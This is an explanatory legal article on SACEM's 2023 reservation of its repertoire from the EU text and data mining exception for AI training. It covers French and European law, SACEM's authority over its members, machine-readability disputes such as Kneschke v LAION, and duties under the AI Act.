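# SACEM's October 2023 opt-out from text and data mining for AI training

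## The European copyright exception for text and data mining

On 12 October 2023 SACEM, the French society that licenses the rights of songwriters, composers and music publishers, declared that nobody may mine its repertoire, the works whose rights it manages, to train artificial intelligence without its prior authorisation. Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital text, sound, images or data to extract information such as patterns and correlations. European Union Directive 2019/790 obliges member states to let anyone copy works for that purpose unless the rightholder objects, usually called an opt-out. SACEM based its opt-out on Article 4(3) of the directive, which forms part of French law as Article L. 122-5-3 of the Intellectual Property Code.

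### SACEM and its members

SACEM (Société des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs de musique) is a collective management organisation, which licenses works and collects payments for many rightholders. A radio station or streaming service can license a very large number of songs through it instead of contacting each songwriter. It is a private body, and Insee's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the French business register, lists it as a *société civile*, a non-commercial form of company. Under its statutes (Sacem, 2024), authors, author-directors, composers and publishers can be members. SACEM manages rights in the words and music of songs, while other organisations manage the separate rights that performers and record companies hold in recordings.

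Sacem turned 175 in 2026. Its *2025 Results* (2026) reports more than 251,000 members, 12% of them from foreign markets. In 2025 it collected €859 million in France and €845 million from abroad. Creative Industries News' *SACEM celebrated its 175th anniversary with record collections* (2026) describes the total, about €1.70 billion, as a record and a rise of 6.5% on the year before. Sacem paid out €1.502 billion to 663,000 artists and publishers, more than twice its membership, so most of those it paid were not members. Cécile Rap-Veber, the chief executive, says digital services, which brought in almost nothing twenty years ago, are now the main source of royalties.

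### Why training involves copying

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights to authorise or forbid particular uses of a work, and so to charge for them. The relevant right here is reproduction. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) sets out Article 2 of an older directive, 2001/29/EC, which extends this right to "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", of all or part of a work.

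Analysing a work does not in itself infringe copyright, which protects the work's form and not the facts that can be learned from it. A musicologist who listens to a thousand songs and counts the chord changes needs no permission. Software, however, needs the files. Consortium Ariane (2025), a French research consortium, lists what mining requires: accessing the data, storing it (even if only temporarily), grouping it, and often converting, merging or cutting it so that a machine can use it. A developer who trains a music model goes through much the same steps. It downloads recordings or lyrics, stores them, converts them to a common format and cuts them into pieces, which creates several copies of each song before the model is trained on it.

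Lawyers disagree about whether training itself involves reproducing the works used. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who independently advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, takes the position that using works to train a language model involves acts of reproduction. His opinion of 3 November 2026 concerns *Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach that court, and considers the trained model separately from the training and the stages before it. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, a paper on the same case, argues more cautiously that training "may involve" such acts. Bonadio (2026) argues in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* that training as such is not reproduction, because the model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the protected expression.

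Bonadio's argument is about what the trained model contains, so it does little to help a developer who has stored downloaded songs on a server. If training does involve temporary copies, Bonadio argues that the mining exception permits them unless there is a valid opt-out. Szpunar's view is also weak as authority. He advised the Court not to answer the questions on training because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the Hungarian publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He reserved the right to refine some of his views on such hypothetical points, and the judges, who are not bound by his opinion, have yet to rule. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) reports that two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are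 also pending. Still, it is hard to deny that building a training set in the ordinary way involves copying, for which a developer needs either permission or an exception.

### Directive 2019/790

A copyright exception permits a use without the author's consent. Before the Directive, French law had no exception well suited to mining. A French report on the new rules, available on the government information site Vie publique, describes mining as hard to reconcile with the exceptions already in French copyright law.

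*Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines text and data mining in Article 2(2) as any "automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. The definition applies regardless of who does the mining or why. It almost certainly covers music, since Recital 8 in the preamble refers to the computational analysis of "text, sounds, images or data".

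Two exceptions build on this definition. Article 3 of the European Union directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. Cultural heritage institutions here means publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio heritage institutions. Both groups must store the copies with an appropriate level of security, as Ireland's Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation notes in its summary of the article.

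Article 3 contains no opt-out, so rightholders cannot stop research mining by reserving their rights. They have only a narrow power to protect the networks and databases that hold the works. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* notes that this power is meant for security and integrity, for instance against a flood of downloads, and that purely commercial reasons do not justify its use. Member states do not have to provide compensation, because the drafters of the Directive expected research mining to do rightholders little or no harm.

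AI companies rely on the mining exception in Article 4, which anyone can use for any purpose, including commercial ones. Paragraph 1 of the EU text covers reproductions and extractions of "lawfully accessible works". It is an exception to the reproduction right in ordinary works and to the corresponding rights in databases, computer programs and press publications, but not to the right to make a work available to the public. A company can therefore invoke Article 4 to copy lyrics for mining, but not to put them on a public website.

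Three conditions come with this freedom:

- The access must be lawful. On Szpunar's reading, as Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports it, a developer may not take training material from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, the large unauthorised collections of books and papers online.
- Retention has a limit. Under paragraph 2 the miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining makes it necessary.
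- There must be no opt-out. Paragraph 3, which IPPT's *Article 4* reproduces, makes the exception conditional on the use not having been "expressly reserved by their rightholders" in an appropriate manner. For works online, machine-readable means (a form that software such as a web crawler can detect and act on without a human reader) are the Directive's example of such a manner.

SACEM used the third condition, under which the exception applies only if the rightholder has not reserved their rights. When a rightholder opts out, the Article 4 exception no longer covers that work, and the existing exclusive right of reproduction applies again.

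### The French version

Member states must write a directive's rules into their own law. France did so for text and data mining with the Ministère de la Culture's *Ordonnance no 2021-1518 du 24 novembre 2021* (2021), which inserted Article L. 122-5-3 into the Intellectual Property Code. Part I of the article repeats the directive's definition of mining almost word for word. Part II contains the research exception. To guard against companies using a university as a front, the exception does not apply where a company that is a shareholder or partner of the research body has privileged access to the results. Part III corresponds to Article 4 of the directive.

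| | Article 4 of the Directive | Article L. 122-5-3 III |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Anyone, for any purpose | Any person, whatever the purpose |
| Access | Works that are lawfully accessible | Works to which the miner has had lawful access |
| Copies | The miner may keep them as long as the mining requires | The miner must store them securely, then destroy them when the mining ends |
| Who may opt out | "Rightholders" | "The author" |
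| How | Expressly and in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means for works online | In an appropriate manner, in particular machine-readable means for works online |

Most of this is the same rule in other words, but two of the differences have consequences for SACEM.

On a strict reading of the French exception, only the songwriter could opt a song out of text and data mining. French Business Law's *Article L122-5-3 of the French Intellectual Property Code* translates the rule as allowing anyone to mine "unless the author has objected in an appropriate manner". SACEM is not an author, and neither are the music publishers among its members, though they hold rights in a great many songs. SACEM, which acts for a quarter of a million members, would therefore have to explain how it acquired the songwriter's right to object. The word "author" in Part III could look deliberate, because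 Part II of the same article uses a wider term, "titulaires de droits d'auteur" (copyright holders), for those who may secure their networks.

The word "author" was probably not meant to exclude other rightholders. The Ministère de la Culture ordinance also applies Article L. 122-5-3 to performances, recordings, broadcasts and press publications. For those, it defines "the author" as the performer, the producer (which can be a record company), the broadcasting company, or the press publisher or agency that holds the right. The research exception in Part II also removes the need for permission "of the authors", and the drafters can hardly have meant that researchers would still need permission from publishers. French courts must also interpret a national text in line with the directive behind it, as far as its wording allows, and the directive uses the term "rightholders". However, none of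 these provisions mentions collective management organisations by name, and SACEM's standing still depends on what its members have transferred to it.

The second difference is how long miners may keep their copies. The Directive lets them keep copies for as long as the mining requires, while the French article requires them to destroy the copies once the mining is over. For a single, finished project, the two rules have nearly the same effect, since mining that has ended no longer requires copies. They differ when a developer wants to keep its training set for other reasons, such as an audit or a lawsuit. Under a regulation in the same code (French Business Law, *Article R122-27 of the French Intellectual Property Code*), anyone who mines under Part III must also give copyright holders, on request, documents that establish both secure storage and destruction of the copies.

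A company that destroys its training data under that duty also destroys the best evidence of what was in it. *Amendement N° 30*, which Midy (2026), a member of the National Assembly, proposed on 5 June 2026, would let miners keep copies for as long as the mining or the needs of proof in litigation require. One reason given in its explanatory note is that the French rule goes further than the Directive. Midy attached the amendment to a bill under which a court would presume, given certain indications, that an AI provider had used a protected work unless the provider proved otherwise. A provider trying to prove this would want its old files. Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, reported that the Assembly did not get to the bill on 11 June. By mid-November the bill had slipped to seventh place on the agenda, its future "more uncertain than ever" according to Burnod (2026), in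 *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*, and the duty to destroy remains in force for now.

### One song, three copies

To see the effect of an opt-out, suppose that a song is lawfully available online and that nobody has reserved any rights in it before a valid opt-out takes effect on 1 June.

A university laboratory copies the song in July to study how melodies have changed over fifty years. The opt-out does not affect the laboratory, because Article 3 and Part II of the French article give rightholders no power to object to such copying. The laboratory owes no fee and may keep its copy for scientific research, including to let others verify the results. It would lose this protection if a company with a stake in the laboratory had privileged access to the findings.

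A company copies the same song in May to train a commercial music generator. No reservation exists then, so the mining exception applies, the company needs no licence and the songwriter receives nothing. In France the company must keep the copy secure, destroy it after the mining and be ready to prove it has done so. Neither text deals expressly with a company that keeps its May copy and uses it to train a second model in July. The better view is probably that the new training run needs new reproductions, if only temporary ones in a computer's memory, and that these are made too late for the exception to apply.

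Another company makes its first copy in July, from the same website, with the same software and for the same kind of product. No exception covers this copy, so the company infringes the exclusive right of reproduction unless it gets permission. The rightholder may refuse or set a price. The opt-out does not itself oblige anyone to pay, since the company can leave the song out of its training data.

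The position of the company that copied the song in July depends on whether the opt-out has a valid form and whether the mining exception covers generative AI at all. The European Copyright Society (2025) accepted that the exception applies to only some of the operations in training, while Szpunar, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union, accepts that it covers generative AI as a general rule. If the exception did not cover its training, the company would need permission with or without an opt-out, and so would the company that copied the song in May.

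## What SACEM declared, and its authority to speak for its members

SACEM acted on the view that the mining exception covers generative AI unless the rightholder objects. In *AI data mining*, the lawyer Brad Spitz (2024) reports that SACEM relied on Article L. 122-5-3 and interpreted the right to object as covering the copies needed to train generative models. SACEM also applies the exception to generative AI providers in a booklet for its members, printed in May 2025. Because SACEM did not argue that generative AI falls outside the exception, its position depends heavily on the objection being valid.

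### The statement of 12 October 2023

SACEM published the statement as a news item on its corporate website, under a title beginning "Pour une intelligence artificielle vertueuse, transparente et équitable" (for virtuous, transparent and fair artificial intelligence). The next day, the music business newsletter Complete Music Update quoted much of it in English in *SACEM formally opts out of European data mining exception* (2023). No machine-readable version of the reservation appears to be public, and neither Spitz nor the newsletter mentions one.

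SACEM may also have written to developers directly. According to a written question by a member of the Assemblée nationale, SACEM and other French authors' societies notified "hundreds" of AI providers of their objection, starting in October 2023. That figure covers all the societies, so it is unclear how many or which providers SACEM itself notified.

SACEM's central statement is that it "intends to restore the exclusive rights of creators" by making data mining subject to prior authorisation. A developer must therefore get permission before it copies anything, and offering to pay afterwards would not comply. The requirement applied from the declaration onward, so SACEM was not claiming that earlier mining had needed its permission.

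The declaration is less clear about who must ask for permission. Its central sentence covers data mining in general, but the next one concerns entities that use SACEM's works "to feed their training databases" and mine them. Spitz reads the demand as applying to companies that develop AI tools. An advertising agency that mined song lyrics to count brand names, without training a model, could argue that SACEM had not expressly reserved its rights against it, as Article 4(3) requires. The 2025 booklet's wording is broader and includes filling a training database as only one example of the mining that needs permission.

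To get permission, developers must also "expressly negotiate the conditions of use". SACEM adds in the booklet that these include financial conditions, and a French trade report from the day of the announcement, reproduced in Electron Libre's *Buy-out*, described the authorisation as "payante" (paid). Spitz concludes that SACEM does not mean to refuse permission, and that it wants the exclusive right back to negotiate licences with the major AI companies. Spitz is surely correct, since a society determined to keep its music out of AI models would have had little reason to mention terms.

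SACEM also said it does not "intend to oppose the development of artificial intelligence", which it believes offers music creators "tremendous opportunities". It asked for a balance between the rights of creators and publishers and the ambitions of AI companies. This statement has no legal effect, but a songwriter could tell from it that SACEM expected AI companies to train on members' works and pay for doing so.

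Rap-Veber, the chief executive, said she wanted AI to become "more virtuous and transparent" and denied that SACEM wanted to ban it or slow its progress. She said much the same when SACEM and its German counterpart, GEMA, presented a joint study of AI in the music sector. The booklet gives some idea of what "transparent" means. In it, SACEM asks for rightholders to be given full disclosure of the protected works that AI tools use.

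Rap-Veber also said that members' works "must not be used without their consent", but the statement requires SACEM's consent. In the passages that Complete Music Update quoted, SACEM did not promise to ask songwriters before licensing their songs for training, though her remark might lead them to expect it.

### Which works the opt-out covers

The statement referred only to SACEM's repertoire. In the booklet, SACEM specifies that it opted out for its "répertoire propre" (own repertoire), meaning works created by its member authors and composers. Members do not need to do anything, because SACEM has already objected on their behalf. This helps because, according to the written question in the Assemblée nationale, most independent authors lack the skills to add metadata or special files to a website.

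The word "own" excludes a lot of music that SACEM handles. When a French radio station plays an American hit, it normally pays SACEM, which has agreements with the foreign societies that represent the song's writers. The opt-out does not cover that hit unless one of its writers belongs to SACEM.

According to the booklet, SACEM's repertoire includes music but also poems and comedy sketches, the dubbing and subtitles of fiction, music videos, documentaries on musical subjects and short extracts from dramatic works for television. A company that trains a language model on film subtitles therefore has as much reason to read SACEM's declaration as one that builds a music generator.

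The opt-out does not cover material that an AI tool generated without any human creative contribution, because SACEM does not accept such material for registration. If a member writes the words of a song and an AI tool generates the music, only the words can enter the repertoire and be covered by the opt-out.

A developer could not be sure whether the opt-out covers works by foreign songwriters with a French publisher. Under Article 1 of SACEM's *Statutes and General Regulations* (2024), a publisher can join and contribute performance rights in works by authors who are not members. The booklet's definition of SACEM's own repertoire suggests that the opt-out's scope depends on who created a work, which would exclude these works. Elsewhere, the booklet defines SACEM's repertoire as what its members have contributed directly, which would include them because publishers are members too.

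### One song, two writers and a label

Suppose Camille, a SACEM member, writes a song's lyrics, and Luca, a member of the Swiss society SUISA, composes the music. A record label owns the recording. In February 2024, a developer copies the audio file from a website where it is lawfully available, in order to train a commercial model.

By then, SACEM had opted out for Camille, but nobody had done so for Luca unless he or his publisher had acted alone, because SUISA (2024) announced its own opt-out only in March. The booklet does not cover songs with a writer from another society, and neither the Directive nor the French article settles whether one co-author's objection protects the whole song. That question hardly matters for the audio file, because the developer cannot copy the file without copying Camille's words, and so needs permission if SACEM's opt-out is valid. If the developer had copied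 only an instrumental version, it would have had a much better argument that nobody had reserved the music.

From March 2024, the developer also has to deal with Luca's society, SUISA, which requires AI providers in Switzerland and other European countries to negotiate a licence with it before they train on its members' works. A licence from SACEM would cover Luca's music only if SUISA had allowed SACEM to license it for AI training.

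SACEM cannot reserve or license the label's rights in the recording, so the label must reserve them itself. If the label has not done so, the mining exception still covers the recording, but this is of little use to the developer while the rights in the song are reserved.

The singer has rights too. Two societies manage performers' rights in France. One of them, Spedidam, announced a reservation on 11 March 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covering recordings by performers who have assigned their rights to it or given it an express mandate. If the singer is one of those performers, a developer who wants the audio file today may need permission from SACEM, SUISA, the label and Spedidam. A developer who wants only Camille's words, from a lawful lyrics page, needs to deal only with SACEM.

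### What members assign to SACEM

SACEM can object for Camille only if she has given it that power. Members assign rights to the society by joining. Under Article 1 of the statutes, authors and composers give SACEM the right to authorise or prohibit public performance of their works, in every country and from the moment they create them. Article 2 gives SACEM the same right over mechanical reproduction, the making of copies, originally on records and now also as digital files. The assignment in Article 2 is exclusive, so the member can no longer grant the right to anyone else.

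The 2024 English edition extends the assignment to reproduction "by any technology known or yet to be invented". The French text, which prevails in a dispute, is slightly broader. Its wording in Sacem's *Statuts, Règlement général* (2021) is "par tous moyens connus ou à découvrir" (by all means known or to be discovered). The same words appear in Sacem's *Statuts, Règlement général* (2015), four years before the Directive.

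SACEM can base its case for authority on this clause. Training a model, or at least preparing the training set, involves copying. The member has given SACEM the exclusive right to prohibit copying by any means, including means that did not exist when the member joined. Opting out prohibits one kind of copying, so SACEM needs no further transfer of rights. The Directive also lets "rightholders" opt out, and SACEM holds the reproduction right.

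Spitz accepts that members grant SACEM exclusive performance and reproduction rights for their present and future works. But he writes that SACEM "seems to consider" that this grant also assigns it the right to object under Article L. 122-5-3, an interpretation he calls "far from obvious". The age of the clause gives his doubt some force, since a songwriter who joined in 2015 could not have had in mind a right that French law created in 2021.

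Article 34 of the statutes helps SACEM somewhat. It lets members assign all their rights or only some of eleven categories, such as broadcasting or reproduction on sound media. None of the categories mentions AI or data mining, but the last is "exploitation rights resulting from future technological developments or changes in legislation". The 2021 ordinance was a change in legislation. A right to object is less clearly an exploitation right, although the right to license training seems to be one.

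Article 34 also creates a difficulty because some members have not assigned all their rights to SACEM. In a notice to members about their assignments, SACEM explains that a document the member has consented to must specify the extent of the assignment. If a composer has entrusted SACEM only with public performance and broadcasting, SACEM seems to have no reproduction right to reserve. Yet the booklet treats the works of all members alike. SACEM's authority is probably sound for members who assigned every category of rights, but doubtful for those who kept their reproduction rights.

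According to Adami's *AI*, the French performers' society consulted its more than 49,000 artists before declaring an opt-out, and they favoured one. In its booklet, SACEM bases its opt-out on the rights it already holds and mentions no consultation. A vote would not in itself have transferred any rights, but it would have made it harder to complain that SACEM had acted without asking its members.

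### Members who disagree

Suppose Camille wants no AI company to use her words on any terms. The opt-out suits her, and she has no reason to challenge it until SACEM signs a licence with a developer. Spitz asks whether such a licence would bind her. He thinks SACEM may need specific authorisation from the members interested in AI licences. Without that authorisation, he argues, SACEM would deny individual creators an effective opt-out of their own, and they might sue both SACEM and its licensees.

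In a comment under the online version of Wolters Kluwer's post *AI data mining*, a reader named Anne Moreau went further, arguing that SACEM must refuse permission to mine because its members have not expressly authorised it to give any. On this view the opt-out is valid, but SACEM cannot permit mining until it has asked each author, which would defeat the opt-out's purpose.

Moreau's argument is hard to accept in full because Article 2 of the statutes assigns SACEM the right "to authorise or prohibit" reproduction. That phrase can hardly let SACEM prohibit training copies but not authorise them. The argument would need a further rule that consent to a new kind of use must be express. It still has some force, because French courts tend to read authors' assignments narrowly.

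In the booklet, SACEM says that only it, and not the member, can authorise use by an AI tool, because members assign their rights to it exclusively. It applies the same reasoning to a songwriter who pastes lyrics into a chatbot whose provider claims, in its terms of use, to own whatever users enter. SACEM's position is that the songwriter has already assigned the rights of mechanical reproduction and communication to the public, and so cannot transfer them to the provider.

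If SACEM is right about the assignment, this settles who may deal with AI companies. Spitz's question about the member who wants no deal at all remains unanswered. The booklet describes no procedure for Camille to keep one song, or all of them, out of a licence SACEM grants.

She might turn to her moral rights, an author's personal rights to be named and to have the work's integrity respected. Moreau thinks data mining affects them. Another reader replied that French law does not let authors assign or waive these rights, so any agreement with an AI company should protect attribution and integrity, for instance by warning users when an output closely resembles a song used in training. The reader wondered whether this was feasible.

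The moral-rights objection limits what SACEM can sell, since SACEM cannot license rights it never received, but it does not weaken the opt-out, which only forbids copying. The objection is also more convincing for a model's output than for its training. A garbled verse published without Camille's name looks like a violation of her moral rights, but it is hard to say how an unseen copy on a server distorts her work or hides her authorship.

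A member who instead wants to let AI developers use her songs freely has slightly more choice. Article 34 lets members authorise uses that bring no commercial advantage, on terms set by SACEM. For these uses, SACEM refers members to its guidance on Creative Commons, a family of standard public licences. She could therefore allow a hobbyist to train a non-commercial model on her songs, but not a company that sells subscriptions.

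Article 34 of SACEM's statutes lets a dissatisfied member withdraw all their rights, or only particular categories or territories, at the end of any calendar year on three months' notice. SACEM announced the opt-out on 12 October 2023, when fewer than three months of the year remained, so a member who gave notice that day could not withdraw until the end of 2024.

Camille would also have to decide which rights to withdraw. There is no category for AI, so she could not be sure that withdrawing the rights arising from future technology would be enough. SACEM might argue that training copies fall under ordinary reproduction rights or the categories for online services. If she withdrew those as well, she would have to license streaming services herself. SACEM's board may charge her an additional deduction for managing a reduced set of rights. SACEM's rules continue to apply to rights included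 in contracts already in force until the end of those contracts' initial term, so an AI licence signed before she left might keep covering her songs for some time.

Once Camille had withdrawn her reproduction rights from SACEM, it would no longer have a basis for objecting on her behalf. She would have to opt out herself, in a form that developers' software can detect, or the mining exception would apply to her songs again.

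## Whether a published statement is enough to bind AI developers

SACEM announced its opt-out in ordinary French prose on its own website. A crawler, a program that collects web pages for AI developers, can copy a song lyric from another site without ever visiting that page. Whether the statement still binds the developer depends on the form the law requires for an opt-out, and the French rule is more favorable to SACEM than the European one.

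### French and European rules on form

Article 4(3) gives machine-readable means only as an example of an appropriate way to reserve rights in online works, which suggests that other ways are possible. Recital 18 in the preamble is stricter. For online content, it allows only machine-readable means, including metadata and a website's terms and conditions. In other cases, it also allows a contract or a unilateral declaration.

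SACEM's statement is a unilateral declaration, so even under recital 18 it should cover a song that a developer copies from a CD or a printed score. It gives weaker protection to songs copied from the open web. A recital is not binding in itself, but courts can give it a lot of weight. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court decided a dispute over a news aggregator that automatically reused publishers' feeds. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the court read recital 18 as a binding instruction, so that a publisher who had not used metadata, tags or other technical means could not rely on its reservation.

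France took the opposite approach. The French government's *Décret n° 2022-928 du 23 juin 2022* (2022) added implementing rules on mining to the Intellectual Property Code. One of them, as translated in French Business Law's *Article R122-28 of the French Intellectual Property Code*, provides that an objection needs no reasons and "may be expressed by any means". It lists metadata and terms of use only as examples for online content. Under that wording, SACEM's statement is a valid objection.

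A developer's best reply is that a French decree cannot relax a condition in the Directive. A French court could hardly interpret the decree's phrase "by any means" in line with the Directive, but it could instead apply Article L. 122-5-3, which ranks above the decree and requires an "appropriate manner". If the court gave that phrase the meaning in recital 18, SACEM's statement would be ineffective for online content. The model clause of the French book publishers' association, SNE (2023), cites Article R. 122-28 in support of terms of use, but also includes a machine-readable tag as a precaution.

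Where the copying happens also matters, because each country's copyright law applies to copies made on its territory. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a reservation for online works is effective in Germany only if it is machine-readable. SACEM's statement might therefore bind a developer that copies lyrics onto a server in Paris but not one that copies them onto a server in Frankfurt.

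### A lyric on someone else's website

Suppose a licensed lyrics site in France publishes lyrics by Camille, the SACEM member from the earlier example. The site's robots.txt file, where the owner lists what crawlers should leave alone, contains no restrictions, and the page has no metadata about mining. A developer's crawler checks both, finds no objection and copies the page into a commercial training set.

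If an objection can take any form, the developer has infringed copyright, because SACEM objected to the mining of Camille's words wherever they appear. If the objection must be machine-readable, the mining exception probably covers the copy, because the crawler responded correctly to everything it could detect on the site.

SACEM's opt-out is difficult for crawlers to follow because it applies to works rather than web addresses. It covers a song on every site, including those that neither SACEM nor the songwriter controls, but a crawler can respect it only by recognising the song, and a lyrics page may not even name the writer. Any crawler can find a robots.txt file, but the file covers only the copy at that address, and only the site's owner can change it.

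That owner may prefer not to block Google's bots. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points to Szpunar's remark that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. A lyrics site that depends on search traffic would risk its own income to protect other people's songs. Google offers a separate control for AI, Google-Extended. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts it as a way to opt out, but the site's owner still has to use it.

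Other societies have tried to make their opt-outs readable by crawlers. ADAGP, which represents visual artists in France, and Adami publish XML files, which software can process without interpreting prose. A crawler on the lyrics site would still have to know that such a file exists and look for it. GEMA requires its licensees to post a machine-readable notice. If the lyrics site had a licence with that condition, the crawler would find the objection on the same site as Camille's words. GEMA's method is the best of these for the open web, although it doesn't cover unlicensed sites and depends on each licensee complying. SACEM could add the same condition to its own licences.

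The letters that French societies reportedly sent to hundreds of AI providers also help SACEM, because a developer that received one can hardly claim it did not know of the objection. Under the French rule, a letter is as valid a way to opt out as any other. Under a strict reading of recital 18, it would have no effect for works available online, even if the developer understood it, and a court might find that result hard to accept.

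### Plain language in the Hamburg courts

The fullest discussion of machine-readability so far comes from photographer Robert Kneschke's lawsuit against LAION, a German association. LAION had copied one of his pictures from a photo agency's website while building a dataset for AI training. The website's terms reserved rights in ordinary language.

In 2024 the regional court in Hamburg dismissed the claim under the research exception, so it did not need to decide whether the agency's reservation was valid, but it commented on the point anyway. According to WIPO's summary, the judges thought the meaning of "machine-readable" should depend on available technology. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that the court leaned towards accepting the agency's terms because large language models can process unstructured text.

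The appeal court rejected Kneschke's appeal, according to its press release of 10 December 2025 (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*). It held that both the research exception and the general mining exception covered LAION's copy. But it disagreed on the form a reservation must take, holding that software must be able to interpret the reservation and leave the work out automatically, not just capture the text. The court applied this test to the technology of late 2021, when LAION made the copy, and found that the agency's prose failed it. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025.

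Parts of this ruling help SACEM. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* reports that the court accepted in principle that an agency's reservation can benefit the photographer it represents, which supports the idea that an intermediary can opt out for creators. SACEM also made its statement in October 2023, when language models were far better at reading prose than in 2021. The statement expressly named data mining, whereas the agency's terms did not, so software would have had to work out whether those terms covered it.

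SACEM's statement is harder for software to find than the agency's terms, which were on the website from which LAION took the photograph. The statement is a news item on a different website from the lyrics, so even a language model that reads French perfectly will not apply it to a lyrics site unless someone has instructed the model to look for it. LAION argued on appeal that software must be able to locate a restriction as well as understand and classify it, and SACEM's statement does not easily meet that requirement.

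Courts elsewhere have been more willing to accept reservations written in prose, but no more lenient about where they are published. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping or data mining in a publicly accessible policy page. Garrigues, a law firm, warns that Article 4(3) cannot work uniformly across the single market if countries differ on what counts as an appropriate reservation. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks terms of use may suffice if current crawlers reliably interpret them. Terms of use belong to a particular site, so his view would help the owner of the lyrics site more than it would help SACEM. These questions are unsettled even in Germany, where Kneschke's case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, according to HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*

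### What the AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models to look for opt-outs. W3C (2025), the web standards body, explains that under Article 53(1)(c) they must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular must identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

SACEM can argue that a company capable of building a language model has the technology to read a statement written in French. But the duty covers only reservations that satisfy Article 4(3), so it doesn't apply to one that isn't in the required form. A company whose model only generates music might also deny that the model is general-purpose.

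The copyright chapter of the 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), signatories promise to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and to follow other appropriate machine-readable protocols that standards organisations adopt or an EU-level process identifies. A published statement is not one of these protocols, so a signatory could keep these promises and still copy Camille's lyrics. But the Code cannot change copyright law, and following it would be no defence if a French court held SACEM's statement to be valid.

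The Commission has not finished that EU process. It consulted on possible protocols around the end of 2025 and planned workshops to agree a list. According to Boek9's *Consultatie EC over protocollen rechtenvoorbehoud op tekst-datamining onder AI-wet en GPAI-gedragscode*, it would publish the list and review it at least every two years. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* still complained that there was no agreed standard and that developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. Industry critics such as Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, oppose mandatory opt-out mechanisms that they consider ineffective and want international standards instead.

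In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support a new signal in robots.txt by 2027. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that site owners could use a few lines to tell all crawlers not to use their content for AI training, instead of listing each crawler by name. The proposal is not an official internet standard, though Cooper thinks adoption by these companies could make it one in practice. The signal would make a condition like GEMA's easier for licensees to meet, but it would not cover a song on a site whose owner does not add the lines.

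A registry would suit SACEM much better. The Commission says it is finalising a study of a registry that would recognise works wherever they appear by their digital fingerprints, which are codes computed from the content itself. Developers could check a lyric or recording against the registry before training on it. Creative Commons also wants an EU registry of opt-outs. If the Commission built one, SACEM could attach its objection to works in a form software can use, but it would have to register the works first.

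The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, the summary must name their crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, with a lower threshold for small companies. SACEM might learn from the summary that a developer had scraped the lyrics site, but not whether the developer had copied Camille's song.

### Whether the exception covers generative AI at all

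Whether a published statement is a valid opt-out matters only if the text and data mining exception covers the training of generative models. If it does not, developers need permission even without an opt-out.

Those who argue that the text and data mining exception covers AI training start with the Directive's broad definition of mining. Training fits that definition fairly well, since a model learns statistical patterns from the works. Numeum's *La propriété intellectuelle à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2024), a paper from the French technology industry, takes this view and points to the opt-out as the rightholders' protection. The AI Act also supports this view, because lawmakers would have had little reason to make providers of general-purpose models respect reservations under Article 4(3) if the exception had nothing to do with training them.

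Opponents reply that the drafters of the 2019 directive had analysis in mind, such as a study of how melodies change over time. A music generator also produces songs that can compete with those it learned from. This objection has a legal basis in the three-step test, which allows copyright exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the rightholder's interests. If developers would otherwise pay to train on songs, free training arguably deprives rightholders of a normal source of income.

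Szpunar considered the test and concluded that it did not exclude training. According to Schrepel, he reached this conclusion even though he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Schrepel, who studies the opinion using competition economics, counts 34 points in which Szpunar makes assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. Schrepel does not say that the unsourced assumptions are wrong, and he calls several of them standard. One is that copyright does not protect authors against competition as such, which answers part of the objection about rival songs.

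The opt-out is the best answer to the loss of licensing income, because rightholders who want to sell training licences can reserve their rights. But if courts recognised only signals that a website's owner can post, many songwriters would have no practical way to protect a market that the law is supposed to leave open to them. SACEM could therefore argue, as a fallback, that unless courts accept its statement as an appropriate reservation, the exception does more harm than the three-step test allows.

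On balance, the argument that the text and data mining exception covers AI training is stronger, mainly because of the broad definition of text and data mining and the AI Act, but courts have not finally settled the question. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) notes that the Hamburg appeal court found it unnecessary to decide whether later training of generative models meets the conditions of the German exception. LAION had used the copies in that case to check whether image descriptions matched the pictures, so they were not training copies in the usual sense.

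### GEMA's cases in Munich

Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that GEMA won against OpenAI in the Munich regional court in November 2025 and that the case is now under appeal. On 31 July 2026, the same court largely ruled in GEMA's favour against Suno, an American company whose tool generates songs from text prompts.

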